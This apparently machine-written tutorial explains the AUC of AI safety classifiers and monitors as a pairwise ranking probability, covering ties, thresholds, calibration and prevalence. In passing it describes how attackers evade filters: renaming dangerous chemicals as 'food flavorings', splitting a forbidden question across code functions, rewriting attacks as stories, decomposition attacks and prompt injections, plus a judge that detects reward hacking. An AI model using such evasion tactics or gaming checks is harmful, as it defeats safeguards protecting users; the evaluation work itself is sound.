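# The AUC of a safety classifier as a pairwise ranking probability, and what it certifies about rare harmful outputs

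## What a safety classifier's AUC counts

A safety classifier scores each prompt sent to an AI system, or each output the system produces, giving higher scores to items that look more harmful. The AUC, or "area under the ROC curve", is a common way to grade these scores with one number. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, counting ties as half. A classifier that scores every harmful item above every benign one has an AUC of 1, and random scores give about 0.5. Many papers call it AUROC.

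AUC is decades older than language models. Part of its appeal is that computing it doesn't require choosing an alarm threshold or estimating how common harm is. Anyone who runs a classifier on real traffic still has to do both, even if its AUC is good.

### From text to score to flag

An input filter checks the user's prompt, and an output filter checks the model's answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) treated these as separate tasks because users mostly ask for information and AI agents mostly supply it. Anthropic's later *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* combthe two in an "exchange" classifier, which judges an output together with its prompt, because attackers had got the model to call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", which look harmless when the answer is read alone. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for models that reason before they answer, also tests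 guard models on the reasoning. An AUC applies only to the kind of item it was computed on, so an AUC for prompts doesn't measure how well a classifier ranks outputs.

The score can be computed in several ways. Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to begin its reply with the word "safe" or "unsafe", and its score comes from the probability of that first word. In *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which describes a guard model for Taiwanese usage, the score is 0.9 if the model writes "unsafe" with probability 0.9, and 0.1 if it writes "safe" with probability 0.9. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a model called LLaDA-Guard to estimate how probable the text would be if its label were "unsafe" and if it were "safe". The score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it can be any number, positive or negative.

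*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes activation probes, which are small models trained on the internal states of the language model they monitor rather than on the text itself. The simplest kind takes a weighted sum of the internal state at each token and averages over the tokens. Probes add little computation because the monitored model already computes those states. The paper also tests prompted judges, which are general language models with instructions for spotting harm. These judges returned a verdict and no graded score. Pair counting still works on verdicts, but many pairs are ties because a verdict has only two possible values.

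The operator picks a threshold, and the system flags every item that scores at or above it. Kramár and colleagues picked theirs by weighting the possible errors: 50 for a false alarm on ordinary traffic, 5 for a missed attack, and 2 for a false alarm on a benign security question that resembles an attack. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, instead calibrated thresholds to a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The two rules could easily give different thresholds for the same scores, but the AUC would be the same.

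### The rates at one threshold

Chu and colleagues tested Llama-Guard-3-8B, an existing guard model, on 665 Taiwanese prompts, a fifth of them harmful. It missed 58 harmful prompts and raised 14 false alarms. The numbers of harmful and harmless prompts it classified correctly follow from these figures.

| | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 75 | 14 | 89 |
| Not flagged | 58 | 518 | 576 |
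| Total | 133 | 532 | 665 |

The *detection rate*, also called recall or true positive rate (TPR), is the share of harmful items that the classifier flags, here 75 of 133, or 56.4%. The *miss rate* is one minus the detection rate, or 43.6%. The *false-alarm rate*, or false positive rate (FPR), is the share of benign items that the classifier flags, here 14 of 532, or 2.6%. *Prevalence* is the share of all items that are harmful, 20% in this test. *Precision* is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 75 of 89, or 84.3%.

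The detection rate and the false-alarm rate are each calculated from one column of the table. Precision uses both columns, so it changes with the balance of harmful and benign items. This matters because the testers chose the 20% share of harmful items. In the pool of prompts they drew from, 7.18% were harmful, and a deployed system may see a far smaller share.

Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more harmful prompts but also flag more harmless ones. The *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve* shows this tradeoff by plotting the detection rate on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. The table above corresponds to one point on the curve, with a false-alarm rate of 0.026 and a detection rate of 0.564.

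### Why the pair count equals the area

Take $m$ harmful items with scores $h_1,\dots,h_m$ and $n$ benign items with scores $b_1,\dots,b_n$. There are $mn$ ways to pair one harmful item with one benign item. The U statistic counts the pairs in which the harmful item scores higher, plus half the number of tied pairs:

$$U=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf 1[h_i>b_j]+\tfrac12\,\mathbf 1[h_i=b_j]\right),\qquad \mathrm{AUC}=\frac{U}{mn}.$$

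Suppose three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four benign prompts score 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The harmful prompt at 0.9 scores higher than all four benign ones, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than three. So $U=4+3+3=10$ out of 12 pairs, and the AUC is $10/12 \approx 0.83$.

If no scores are tied, we can connect this count to the area under the ROC curve in four steps.

1. Put the threshold above every score. The system flags nothing, both rates are zero, and the curve starts in the bottom left corner.
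2. Lower the threshold past one score at a time. Each harmful item raises the detection rate by $1/m$, so the curve steps up. Each benign item raises the false-alarm rate by $1/n$, so the curve steps right.
3. Under each step to the right stands a column of width $1/n$. Its height is the detection rate at that moment, which is the share of harmful items that score above the benign item in question.
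4. Add up the columns. The one for benign item $j$ has area $\frac1n\cdot\frac{\#\{i:\,h_i>b_j\}}{m}$. Summed over all benign items, the counts in the numerators come to $U$, so the whole area is $U/(mn)$.

In the example, one of the three harmful prompts scores above the benign prompt at 0.8, so that benign prompt's column has area $\frac14\cdot\frac13=\frac1{12}$. All three harmful prompts score above each of the other three benign prompts, whose columns have area $\frac3{12}$ each. The total area is again $\frac{10}{12}$.

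Sorting the scores gives the same count as comparing every pair, and it is faster on large test sets. We rank all the scores from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the harmful items to get $R$. Then $U=R-m(m+1)/2$, because the subtracted term removes the part of each rank that comes from the item itself and from other harmful items below it. In the example, the harmful items have ranks 4, 5 and 7, so $U=16-6=10$. *AUC & Mann-Whitney-U Test*, a set of lecture slides from Introduction to Machine Learning, shows each harmful item's rank as a horizontal bar and stacks the bars. Cutting off a staircase of area $m(m+1)/2$ leaves a region of area $U$ inside a rectangle of area $mn$.

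### Where the idea comes from

The statistic was introduced to test whether two samples come from the same distribution. Mann and Whitney (1947), in *On a Test of Whether one of Two Random Variables is Stochastically Larger...*, defined $U$ from relative ranks and tabulated its probabilities for samples of up to eight each. They assumed continuous distributions, where ties have probability zero. Frank Wilcoxon had proposed an equivalent test in 1945 but worked out only a few points of the distribution. Because the tests are equivalent, the names Wilcoxon and Mann–Whitney often appear together.

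The link to the ROC curve came from the psychology of perception. In a two-alternative forced-choice experiment, a subject gets two stimuli, one of pure noise and one of noise plus a signal, and has to say which is which. David Green and John Swets showed that the area under the ROC curve equals the probability of choosing correctly. *The area above the ordinal dominance graph* (Bamber, 1975) then related that probability to the Mann–Whitney statistic.

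Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, put the pieces together for radiologists. In their worked example, one reader rated 109 CT images from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal" on a five-point scale. The reader never compared two images side by side. But the 51 abnormal and 58 normal images make 2,958 pairs, and with half credit for ties the ratings got 2,642 of them right, or 0.893. That agreed exactly with the area under the curve that joins the points with straight lines. They stressed that the result holds whatever shape the two score distributions have. (Their $W$ is already divided by the number of pairs. $U$ is the raw count here, as it is in MathWorld's *Mann-Whitney U-Test*.)

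Textbooks usually state the null hypothesis of the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test as "the two distributions are the same". Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, argues that the test actually tests a narrower hypothesis, that AUC = 0.5. Grendár simulated two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, and the average AUC was 0.5000. Suppose the wide distribution held the scores of harmful prompts and the narrow one the scores of benign prompts. A threshold 0.3 above the shared mean would flag about 46% of the harmful prompts and about 0.1% of the benign ones. Many operators would be happy with that classifier, even though its AUC is no better than chance. A classifier can also have a high AUC and perform poorly at the threshold where it is used, which is more worrying in practice.

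### Rescaling the scores

$U$ depends only on which of two scores is larger, so any transformation that preserves the order of the scores preserves the AUC. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves this by noting that if $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(h)>g(b)$ exactly when $h>b$, and equal scores stay equal, so every pair keeps its credit. Rounding scores to one decimal place never reverses the order of two scores, but it is not strictly increasing, so it can create ties and change the AUC.

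AUC is useful for comparing classifiers whose scores are on different scales. A LLaDA-Guard score can be $-7$ or $+12$, while a Llama Guard score lies between 0 and 1. We can compute an AUC for each without converting the scores to a common scale.

The AUC does not measure calibration, which is whether the scores are right as probabilities. If scores are calibrated, about 80% of the items scored 0.8 are harmful. Dividing every score in the seven-prompt example by 100 leaves the AUC at 0.83, but the most dangerous prompt now has a stated 0.9% chance of being harmful, and a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), which deals with medical classifiers, states that the AUC "entirely disregards calibration".

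Calibration has to be measured separately because AUC does not reveal it. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1). The expected calibration error groups items by predicted probability and averages the gap between the prediction and the actual share of harmful items in each group. Lek and colleagues report an expected calibration error of 0.0875 for LLaDA-Guard and 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a rival guard model.

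A classifier that is well calibrated on a test set may not be well calibrated on other data. LLaDA-Guard's formula for turning its score into a probability assumes that harmful and benign items are equally common. In traffic where harm is rare, the same formula would overstate the probability of harm for nearly every item, though the ranking would not change.

### Changing the prevalence

Each pair contains one harmful item and one benign item. If benign traffic grows a hundredfold and the new items are of the same kind as the old, the number of pairs and the expected number ranked correctly both grow a hundredfold, so the expected AUC stays the same.

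*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) starts with 100 positive scores drawn from a bell curve centred on 1.5 and 100 negative scores from one centred on 0, both with standard deviation 1. Repeating each negative 99 times cuts the prevalence from 50% to 1%. This changed the average precision, which summarises the share of flagged items that are truly positive as the threshold falls, but not the AUC. The AUC's stability is the main reason a value from a balanced test set can be informative about a system where harm is rare, and also why an operator cannot use it to work out how many alerts will be genuine.

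The argument holds only if the items *within* each class stay the same, which is seldom true of real traffic. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) compares 595 pairs of scoring methods across several tasks. In 239 of those comparisons, one method had the higher AUC on every task, yet in 66 of the 239 the order reversed under some mixture of the tasks. The reversals come from comparing a positive from one task with a negative from another, whose scores may be on different scales. Replacing each score with its relative position within its own task eliminated all 66 reversals.

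A safety classifier can have the same problem. Suppose it gives cybersecurity prompts higher scores than ordinary chat, whether they are harmful or benign. Its AUC will then change with the share of cybersecurity prompts in each class, even if its ranking within each topic stays the same. So although the AUC does not depend on prevalence, it can still be different in deployment if the mix of topics within each class is different.

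### Ranking, alarms and harm that gets through

People cite a high AUC to support three different claims: that the classifier ranks well, that it makes a usable alarm, and that few harmful outputs will reach users.

The AUC measures ranking, so it directly supports claims about the classifier's ranking, at least for items like those in the test and within the sampling error of the estimate.

A safety classifier has to work at a particular threshold, usually one that produces very few false alarms. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested a 9-billion-parameter safety classifier with an AUC of 0.94. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it detected 30% of harmful prompts. Both results can hold because the AUC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, so the range from 0 to 1% gets only a hundredth of the weight.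 Most of the pairs that count toward the 0.94 involve benign prompts that score far below the threshold.

The AUC is even less informative about how many harmful outputs reach users, because that also depends on how many the model produces. Suppose a model produces a million outputs a day, 100 of them harmful. An output filter that detects 30% of the harmful ones lets 70 through, and one that detects 80% lets 20 through. If the model improves until it produces only 5 harmful outputs a day, at most 5 reach users even without a filter. An input filter's AUC is less informative still, because the filter scores prompts, and the model may refuse a harmful prompt or give a harmful answer to one that looks benign. For example, Anthropic describes attackers who scatter a forbidden question across the functions of a codebase and have the model reassemble it.

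The AUC is also limited because it concerns a harmful item drawn at random from a test set, while someone trying to get past a filter will pick prompts that score low. For example, at one fixed threshold, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests missed 8.6% of short attack prompts, but 42.5% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories to disguise them.

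## Computing the AUC when many scores are tied

The method of ranking the scores and adding up the ranks of the harmful outputs assumed that no two scores are equal, but safety classifiers often produce ties. A judge that answers "yes" or "no" has only two possible scores, and one that grades from 1 to 10 has ten. When ties are common, the rule for counting them can change the AUC by more than the gap between the AUCs of two competing classifiers.

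### Average ranks

When several items share a score, the rank of each is the average of the positions they occupy in the sorted list of all scores. Subtracting $m(m+1)/2$ from the sum of the harmful items' ranks still gives $U$, and the AUC is still $U/(mn)$.

Suppose a judge gives four harmful prompts the scores 9, 9, 5 and 2, and six benign prompts the scores 9, 5, 2, 1, 1 and 1.

| Score | Harmful | Benign | Positions | Average rank |
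|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1–3 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4–5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 6–7 | 6.5 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 8–10 | 9 |

The harmful ranks add up to $9+9+6.5+4.5=29$. So $U=29-10=19$, and the AUC is $19/24\approx 0.792$.

Comparing the pairs one by one gives the same answer. Each harmful prompt with a score of 9 scores above five benign prompts and ties with one. The harmful prompt with a score of 5 scores above four, ties with one and scores below one. The harmful prompt with a score of 2 scores above three, ties with one and scores below two. In total, 17 pairs are ranked correctly, 4 are tied and 3 are ranked incorrectly, which gives $17+\tfrac12\cdot 4=19$.

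To see why average ranks produce half credit, take a block of $a$ harmful and $b$ benign items that share a score, with $k$ items below them. Their average position is

$$k+\frac{a+b+1}{2}=k+\frac{a+1}{2}+\frac{b}{2}.$$

The last term gives each harmful item half a point for every benign item in its block. The middle term adds up to $a(a+1)/2$ over the block's harmful items. Subtracting $m(m+1)/2$ removes that amount for every block, along with the lower-scoring harmful items counted in $k$.

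Other rules for counting ties change the AUC of the ten scores. It is $17/24\approx0.708$ if ties count as losses, $21/24=0.875$ if they count as wins, and $17/20=0.85$ if tied pairs are left out. A reader who sees only "AUC = 0.85" can't tell which rule produced it, so it is worth reporting the numbers of wins, ties and losses alongside the AUC. These counts also distinguish classifiers with similar AUCs. A classifier that gives every prompt the same score has an AUC of 0.5 and only ties, while one that scores at random on a continuous scale has an AUC of about 0.5 and no ties.

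The radiology example from Hanley and McNeil shows how much the treatment of ties can matter on a five-point scale. Its 2,958 pairs split into 2,487 wins, 310 ties and 161 losses. Counting each tie as half a win gives the published AUC of 0.893. Counting ties as losses would have given 0.841, and counting them as wins would have given 0.946.

### Where ties come from

Coarse scales are an obvious source of ties, but a finer scale can also produce many ties if the judge gives a few values much more often than the rest. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had the language model GPT-5-mini grade 2,284 answers to maths, science, coding and general requests on 13 different numerical scales. On a scale from 0 to 5, it gave the top score to 78.9% of the answers. On an unusual scale from 6.2 to 7.2, it gave exactly 7.0 to 58.5% of them, although the scale allowed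 many other values.

A scoring rubric can encourage ties. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) studies a judge that looks for reward hacking, in which an AI agent earns credit for a task by exploiting the checker instead of doing the work. The judge is prompted to give a suspicion score between 0 and 1, but the prompt describes only four bands: 0.0–0.1, 0.2–0.4, 0.5–0.7 and 0.8–1.0. A judge that follows the bands and scores to one decimal place can give only eleven different scores, and probably uses fewer.

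Counts also produce ties. A monitor that counts the suspicious steps in an agent's work will give many harmless runs a score of 0. In *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation*, Perez-Acuna, Martín and Yelmo (2026) ran language models 24 times to propose security requirements for a factory system, and scored each of 183 candidate requirements by the number of runs that proposed it. Experts had marked 72 candidates as valid and 111 as hallucinated. With at most 25 possible scores, ties were unavoidable, and many candidates were proposed by exactly one run.

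Other ties can arise after the classifier has scored the prompts, either from deliberate rounding or from limited numerical precision. For example, the usual formula for turning log-odds $x$ into a probability is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, and in 32-bit arithmetic the result is exactly 1 once $x$ exceeds about 17. Two prompts with log-odds of 20 and 30 then tie, although the classifier had ranked one above the other. Computing the AUC from the log-odds avoids this.

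### Crowded scores are not always tied

A histogram of a judge's probabilities often shows one spike near 0, another near 1 and little in between, but this doesn't mean that many scores are exactly tied. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) checked whether such scores were tied. They had three open models solve maths problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, then judge whether their own answers were correct. The score was the probability that the judge's verdict would be "yes" rather than "no".

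| Judge and dataset | Answers | Scores within 0.02 of 0 or 1 | Distinct scores | Largest tied group | AUC of the verdict | AUC of the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,270 | 144 | 64 | 0.703 | 0.848 |
| Qwen2.5, GSM8K | 1,319 | 1,260 | 137 | 58 | 0.582 | 0.873 |
| Llama 3.1, GSM8K | 1,307 | 977 | 688 | 17 | 0.545 | 0.697 |
| Gemma 3, MATH | 4,883 | 4,654 | 418 | 173 | 0.602 | 0.822 |
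| Qwen2.5, MATH | 4,949 | 4,408 | 668 | 162 | 0.614 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.1, MATH | 4,466 | 3,039 | 1,686 | 74 | 0.522 | 0.696 |

Between 68% and 96% of the scores lay within 0.02 of an endpoint, but the largest groups of exactly equal scores contained only 17 to 173 scores. Scores of 0.9991 and 0.9987 look the same in a histogram, but the AUC counts a pair with those scores as a win or a loss.

We can bound the effect of the remaining ties. Gemma 3 got 80 of its GSM8K answers wrong and 1,239 right. No tied group has more than 64 members, so a wrong answer can tie with at most 63 right ones. At most about 5% of the pairs are therefore tied, and counting them all as wins or all as losses would move the AUC of 0.848 by at most about 0.025. Rounding the same scores to two decimals could create far more ties, because every score from 0.995 up would become 1.00.

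These are maths answers rather than harmful prompts, and a safety judge's scores may cluster differently. Counting the distinct scores and finding the size of the largest tied group takes a minute on any test set.

### The AUC of a yes/no verdict

The last two columns of the table come from the same judge scoring the same answers, and differ only in whether the score is the judge's probability or its verdict alone. The verdict has a much lower AUC, and we can see why by calculating that AUC from the rates at the verdict's single threshold.

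Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. A harmful item wins against a benign one if the classifier flags the harmful item and not the benign one, which happens in a share $d(1-f)$ of the pairs. The pair is tied if the classifier flags both or neither, which happens in a share $df+(1-d)(1-f)$. With half credit,

$$\mathrm{AUC}=d(1-f)+\tfrac12\big[df+(1-d)(1-f)\big]=\frac{d+(1-f)}{2}.$$

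The AUC of a verdict is the average of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate. This average is also called balanced accuracy.

In a test on Taiwanese prompts, Llama-Guard-3-8B had a detection rate of 56.4% and a false-alarm rate of 2.6%. If we keep only whether each of the 665 prompts was flagged, and not its score, the AUC is $(0.564+0.974)/2\approx0.769$. Of the 70,756 pairs, 38,850 are wins, 812 are losses and 31,094 are ties. Almost 44% of the pairs are tied, mostly because the classifier flagged neither prompt. Counting ties as losses gives 0.549, counting them as wins gives 0.989, and leaving them out gives 0.980.

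Muschelli's *ROC and AUC with a binary predictor: a potentially misleading metric* (2020), cited in *Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024), addresses this case. An ordinary AUC summarises how a classifier performs over many thresholds, but a verdict has only one threshold that separates anything, so its ROC curve is two straight lines joining that threshold's point to the corners. By the formula, a verdict that catches 60% of harmful prompts with no false alarms has an AUC of 0.8, and so does one that catches every harmful prompt but also flags 40% of benign ones. No operator would treat these as equivalent, and reporting the true and false positive rates would show the difference.

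The formula also makes it unfair to compare the AUC of a new classifier's continuous scores with the AUC of a judge's verdicts, because some of the gain may come only from discarding the judge's probabilities. In Gulati and Wunder's results, discarding them lowered the AUC by up to 0.29 (Qwen2.5 on GSM8K), so they compared their own method with the judge's probability.

### Straight segments and thresholds nobody can set

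A threshold cannot separate items with the same score. As it falls past a score that $a$ harmful and $b$ benign items share, all of them become flagged at once. The detection rate rises by $a/m$ and the false-alarm rate by $b/n$ in a single jump. For the ten scores above, the only available points are these:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| above 9 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.167 |
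| 5 | 0.75 | 0.333 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) calls the bare points the "raw ROC diagnostic" and joins them with straight lines to get the empirical curve. Joining them this way gives each tied pair half credit. The sloping line across a tied block leaves a triangle of area $\frac12\cdot\frac am\cdot\frac bn$ beneath it, which is half a point for each of the block's $ab$ tied pairs, divided by $mn$. Bamber proved in 1975 that the area by the trapezoidal rule equals the average credit over all pairs, and *Machine Learning Classifiers Do Not Improve the Prediction of Academic Risk* (2018) restates the result. If we instead go right and then up across each tied block, ties get no credit and the area for our ten scores is 0.708, while going up and then right gives ties full credit and an area of 0.875.

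No threshold produces the points between the two ends of a sloping line. The only way to reach them from these scores is to flag items within the block at random. Flagging each item in the block with probability one half gives, on average, the point halfway along the line.

Suppose 2% of benign prompts and 40% of harmful ones share the top score. A threshold at that score has a false-alarm rate of 2% and a detection rate of 40%, and any higher threshold flags nothing. No fixed threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate below 2%, so an operator who can tolerate only 1% cannot use this classifier as it stands. But the ROC curve passes through a false-alarm rate of 1% and a detection rate of 20%, and software that interpolates will report that 20% as the detection rate at 1% false alarms.

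The operator could reach that point by flipping a coin for every prompt with the top score. This is a poor defence if attackers can retry. A prompt with a 50% chance of getting through on each attempt has about a 94% chance of getting through at least once in four attempts.

Random choice is less of a problem when the scores decide which items people will review. Gulati and Wunder select a fixed number of answers for review rather than everything above a threshold. If the cutoff falls inside a tied group, they report the average result over all the ways of filling the remaining places. At a cutoff of 5% of the answers, the tied groups had only one or two members, so the choice among tied answers hardly mattered.

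Even without exact ties, clusters of similar scores can make results at a single threshold unstable. Belenky and colleagues deleted the 1, 2, 3 or 5 most telling actions from each transcript before showing it to the judge. The detection rate at a 5% false-alarm rate was 0.60, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.61, respectively. They attribute these changes to small shifts in the distribution of scores near the threshold.

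### What half credit assumes

Half credit gives the AUC we would expect if we broke every tie at random, because each tied pair would then become a win half the time. This makes half credit a fair description of the scores the system produces. It adds no information and neither rewards nor penalizes a classifier for ties.

An AUC computed from many tied scores may still understate how well the judge can tell cases apart. A radiologist who rates two scans "probably abnormal" may find one slightly more worrying than the other, but a five-point scale can't record that difference. Hanley and McNeil pointed out that a coarse scale therefore tends to underestimate the area under the underlying smooth curve. In their example, fitting smooth curves to the same ratings gave 0.905 and 0.911 instead of 0.893. Those fits assumed bell-shaped distributions of suspicion, and the extra area depends on that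 assumption.

When a language model gives two responses the same score, the probabilities it assigned to each possible score can help rank them. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had judges separately grade pairs of responses to the same request on a nine-point scale, where the better response was already known. When each response was given the score GPT-4o considered most probable, 17% of the pairs in the RewardBench dataset were tied. Among these tied pairs, the average of all nine scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave to each, favoured the better response 72% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

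The improvement on tied pairs accounts for nearly all the benefit of using the average. For GPT-4o, an extra 22 percentage points on the 17% of pairs that were tied adds 3.7 points to overall accuracy, which rose by 4.0, from 84.0% to 88.0%. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, 35% of the pairs were tied and the average got 69% of them right, which predicts a gain of 6.7 points. The actual gain was 7.1. Using only the top score discarded information from the judges that distinguished the two items in many of the tied pairs.

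### Finer scales

The easiest remedy is to ask the judge for a finer score. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* with 12 judge models, which rated pairs of responses on a 1–5 scale and a 1–10 scale. The paper reports how often each judge rated the preferred response strictly higher than the other, and how often at least as high. The difference between these two rates is the share of ties, which fell for every model, from between 43% and 69% on the 1–5 scale to between 23% and 48% on the 1–10 scale.

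But breaking ties is only useful if the judge breaks them the right way. Accuracy under half credit, which is a model's strict wins plus half its ties, barely changed. It rose by 0.6 percentage points on average, and individual models ranged from a loss of 0.9 to a gain of 3.4. InternLM2.5 20B is the clearest case. Its ties fell from 69% to 34%, but its accuracy under half credit went from 51.4% to 51.2%, because it had replaced ties with guesses. Counting only strict wins would have shown its accuracy doubling, from 16.9% to 34.3%.

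A much finer scale doesn't reliably reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues moved from a 9-point to a 99-point scale and took the most probable score, ties fell from 35% to 24% for Llama-3.1-8B but rose from 17% to 20% for GPT-4o. This fits with Kim and colleagues' finding that some numbers come up more often than others.

Instructions that make scores more consistent can add ties. On the 6.2–7.2 scale, Kim and colleagues told the judge to give the maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer. For one set of maths problems, the share of scores that differed by more than 10 points (out of 100) from those on a standard scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. But 95.4% of the answers received the maximum score, so no threshold could separate them.

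This evidence about the AUC is indirect. Each pair in the studies by Girrbach and Wang consists of two responses to one request, whereas an AUC compares every harmful item with every benign one. Kim and colleagues used AUCs to compare how well judge models tell right answers from wrong ones, and the values ranged from 0.696 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.934 for GPT-5.4. But they measured the effect of the scale by how far scores moved, and scores can move a long way without changing order.

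### Probabilities and repeated judgments

The evidence for using the judge's token probabilities is stronger. The probability's AUC was 0.145 to 0.291 higher than the verdict's in all six rows of Gulati and Wunder's table. Wang and colleagues also compared other ways of asking for a judgment, and the probability-weighted average beat the most probable answer in 92 of their 120 cases.

For these judges, two practical details had little effect on the AUC. The first is that commercial services often return probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens. When Gulati and Wunder recomputed their scores with that limit, no AUC changed by more than 0.0001. The second is which tokens count as "no". In Gemma 3's vocabulary, 765 tokens match a loose rule that accepts anything starting with "no", including "November". Switching to an exact match changed the AUC by at most 0.0011.

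A bigger problem is that reasoning before the verdict narrows the judge's score distribution. When Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4o for a brief explanation before its score, the standard deviation of that distribution fell from about 0.10 to 0.04 of the scale's width. The explanation has already settled the score by the time the model writes it, so the probabilities add less information. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the weighted average from 72.7% to 79.3%, but raised that of the most probable score only from 69.6% to 72.2%. Some judges also can't answer in the required form. Prometheus, a model trained for grading, didn't follow the prompts that Girrbach and colleagues needed for reading off probabilities, so they trained a probe on its internal states instead.

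If probabilities aren't available, we can run the judge several times with random sampling and average the ratings. The average of ten ratings from 1 to 5 can take 41 values, while a single rating can take only five. Girrbach and colleagues found that across ten samples, the most consistent judges gave their most common rating 70–80% of the time and the least consistent 40–50%, so there is plenty of variation to average. If the judge writes only a rating, the average of many samples approaches the probability-weighted score, so sampling estimates the same number with more computation. Averaging doesn't help break ties if the judge's rating of an output never changes between runs.

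The votes that Perez-Acuna and colleagues collected average over different models as well as repeated runs. A single run gives each candidate a yes/no verdict, and the best configuration of model and settings had an AUC of 0.699 by the formula above. Counting votes over all 24 runs raised the AUC to 0.817. Candidates with a single vote were still tied, which produced a long straight segment at the end of the ROC curve. Weighting each vote by the reliability of the model that produced it broke some of these ties and raised the AUC to 0.869. The team estimated the weights from the same candidates, but weighting also beat plain counting in most tests on held-out candidates.

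### How software counts ties

In *Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2024) examined ten tools, including scikit-learn, TensorFlow and several R packages, in the versions available in August 2023. They found that most gave identical AUCs.

The ten tools did not agree on the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. In one test, a yes/no prediction of cell type for 836,148 cells, they returned six different values for the same predictions, from 0.416 to 0.684. The tools differ in how they cross a tied block. Some draw a straight line between the points on either side, which Chen and colleagues warn can give values that are too high. Others use a curve based on the average over all orders of the tied items. *Average precision* uses steps, multiplying the precision at each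 threshold by the increase in the detection rate and adding up the results. scikit-learn offers both the straight lines and the steps, so naming the package doesn't identify the method. One R package, PerfMeas, kept tied items in the order of the input file.

For our ten scores, the step method gives an average precision of $0.5\cdot\frac23+0.25\cdot\frac35+0.25\cdot\frac47\approx0.626$. Perez-Acuna and colleagues use a formula for the expected average precision when tied items are in random order, which gives 0.726. Breaking ties by file order could give anything from 0.585 to 0.854. The AUC is 0.792 whether it is computed as the trapezoidal area or as the average over random orders. Because these methods give different values for average precision, a report should name the package, version and function used to compute it.

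Homemade code can mishandle ties even for the AUC. A loop that counts pairs with "greater than" treats ties as losses, and one that uses "greater than or equal to" treats them as wins. If code sorts the scores without averaging the ranks of tied items, its result can depend on the order of the file. With a sort that keeps tied items in their original order, our example gives 0.708 if the harmful prompts come first and 0.875 if they come last. Running the ten scores through the program will reveal any of these mistakes, since only half credit for ties gives 0.792.

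## Choosing the harmful and benign prompts

The AUC depends on which harmful and benign prompts are compared. The "random" prompts in its definition are drawn at random from the test set, because nobody has a list of all harmful prompts to sample from. Testers put together a harmful set and a benign set, usually from public datasets, and the AUC measures how well the classifier separates those two sets.

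*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) reports AUCs for the same guard models on two test sets. On decomposition attacks, which split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, Llama Guard 4 had an AUC of 0.913 and Qwen3Guard 0.897. On prompt injections, instructions an attacker plants in text an AI agent will read, Llama Guard 4 had 0.803 and Qwen3Guard 0.634. The decomposition results alone would suggest that the two guards are about equally good.

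### The mixture rule

Suppose the harmful prompts fall into categories, with $m_k$ prompts in category $k$, and the benign prompts fall into types, with $n_l$ prompts of type $l$. Every harmful–benign pair belongs to exactly one combination of category and type. If $U_{kl}$ is the U statistic for one combination, the overall $U$ is the sum of them all. The AUC for that combination alone is $A_{kl}=U_{kl}/(m_k n_l)$, so

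$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{k}\sum_{l}U_{kl}=\sum_{k}\sum_{l}\frac{m_k}{m}\cdot\frac{n_l}{n}\cdot A_{kl}.$$

The overall AUC is exactly the weighted average of the AUCs for each combination of harmful category and benign type. Each weight is the category's share of the harmful prompts times the type's share of the benign prompts. This still holds when ties get half credit.

The rule appears in fairness research, where the groups consist of people. *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) states it as a proposition, and *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (2023) writes it in terms of pair counts. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) derives it from the law of total probability by first drawing a group for the positive item and one for the negative item, then taking the probability that the positive item scores higher given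 those groups.

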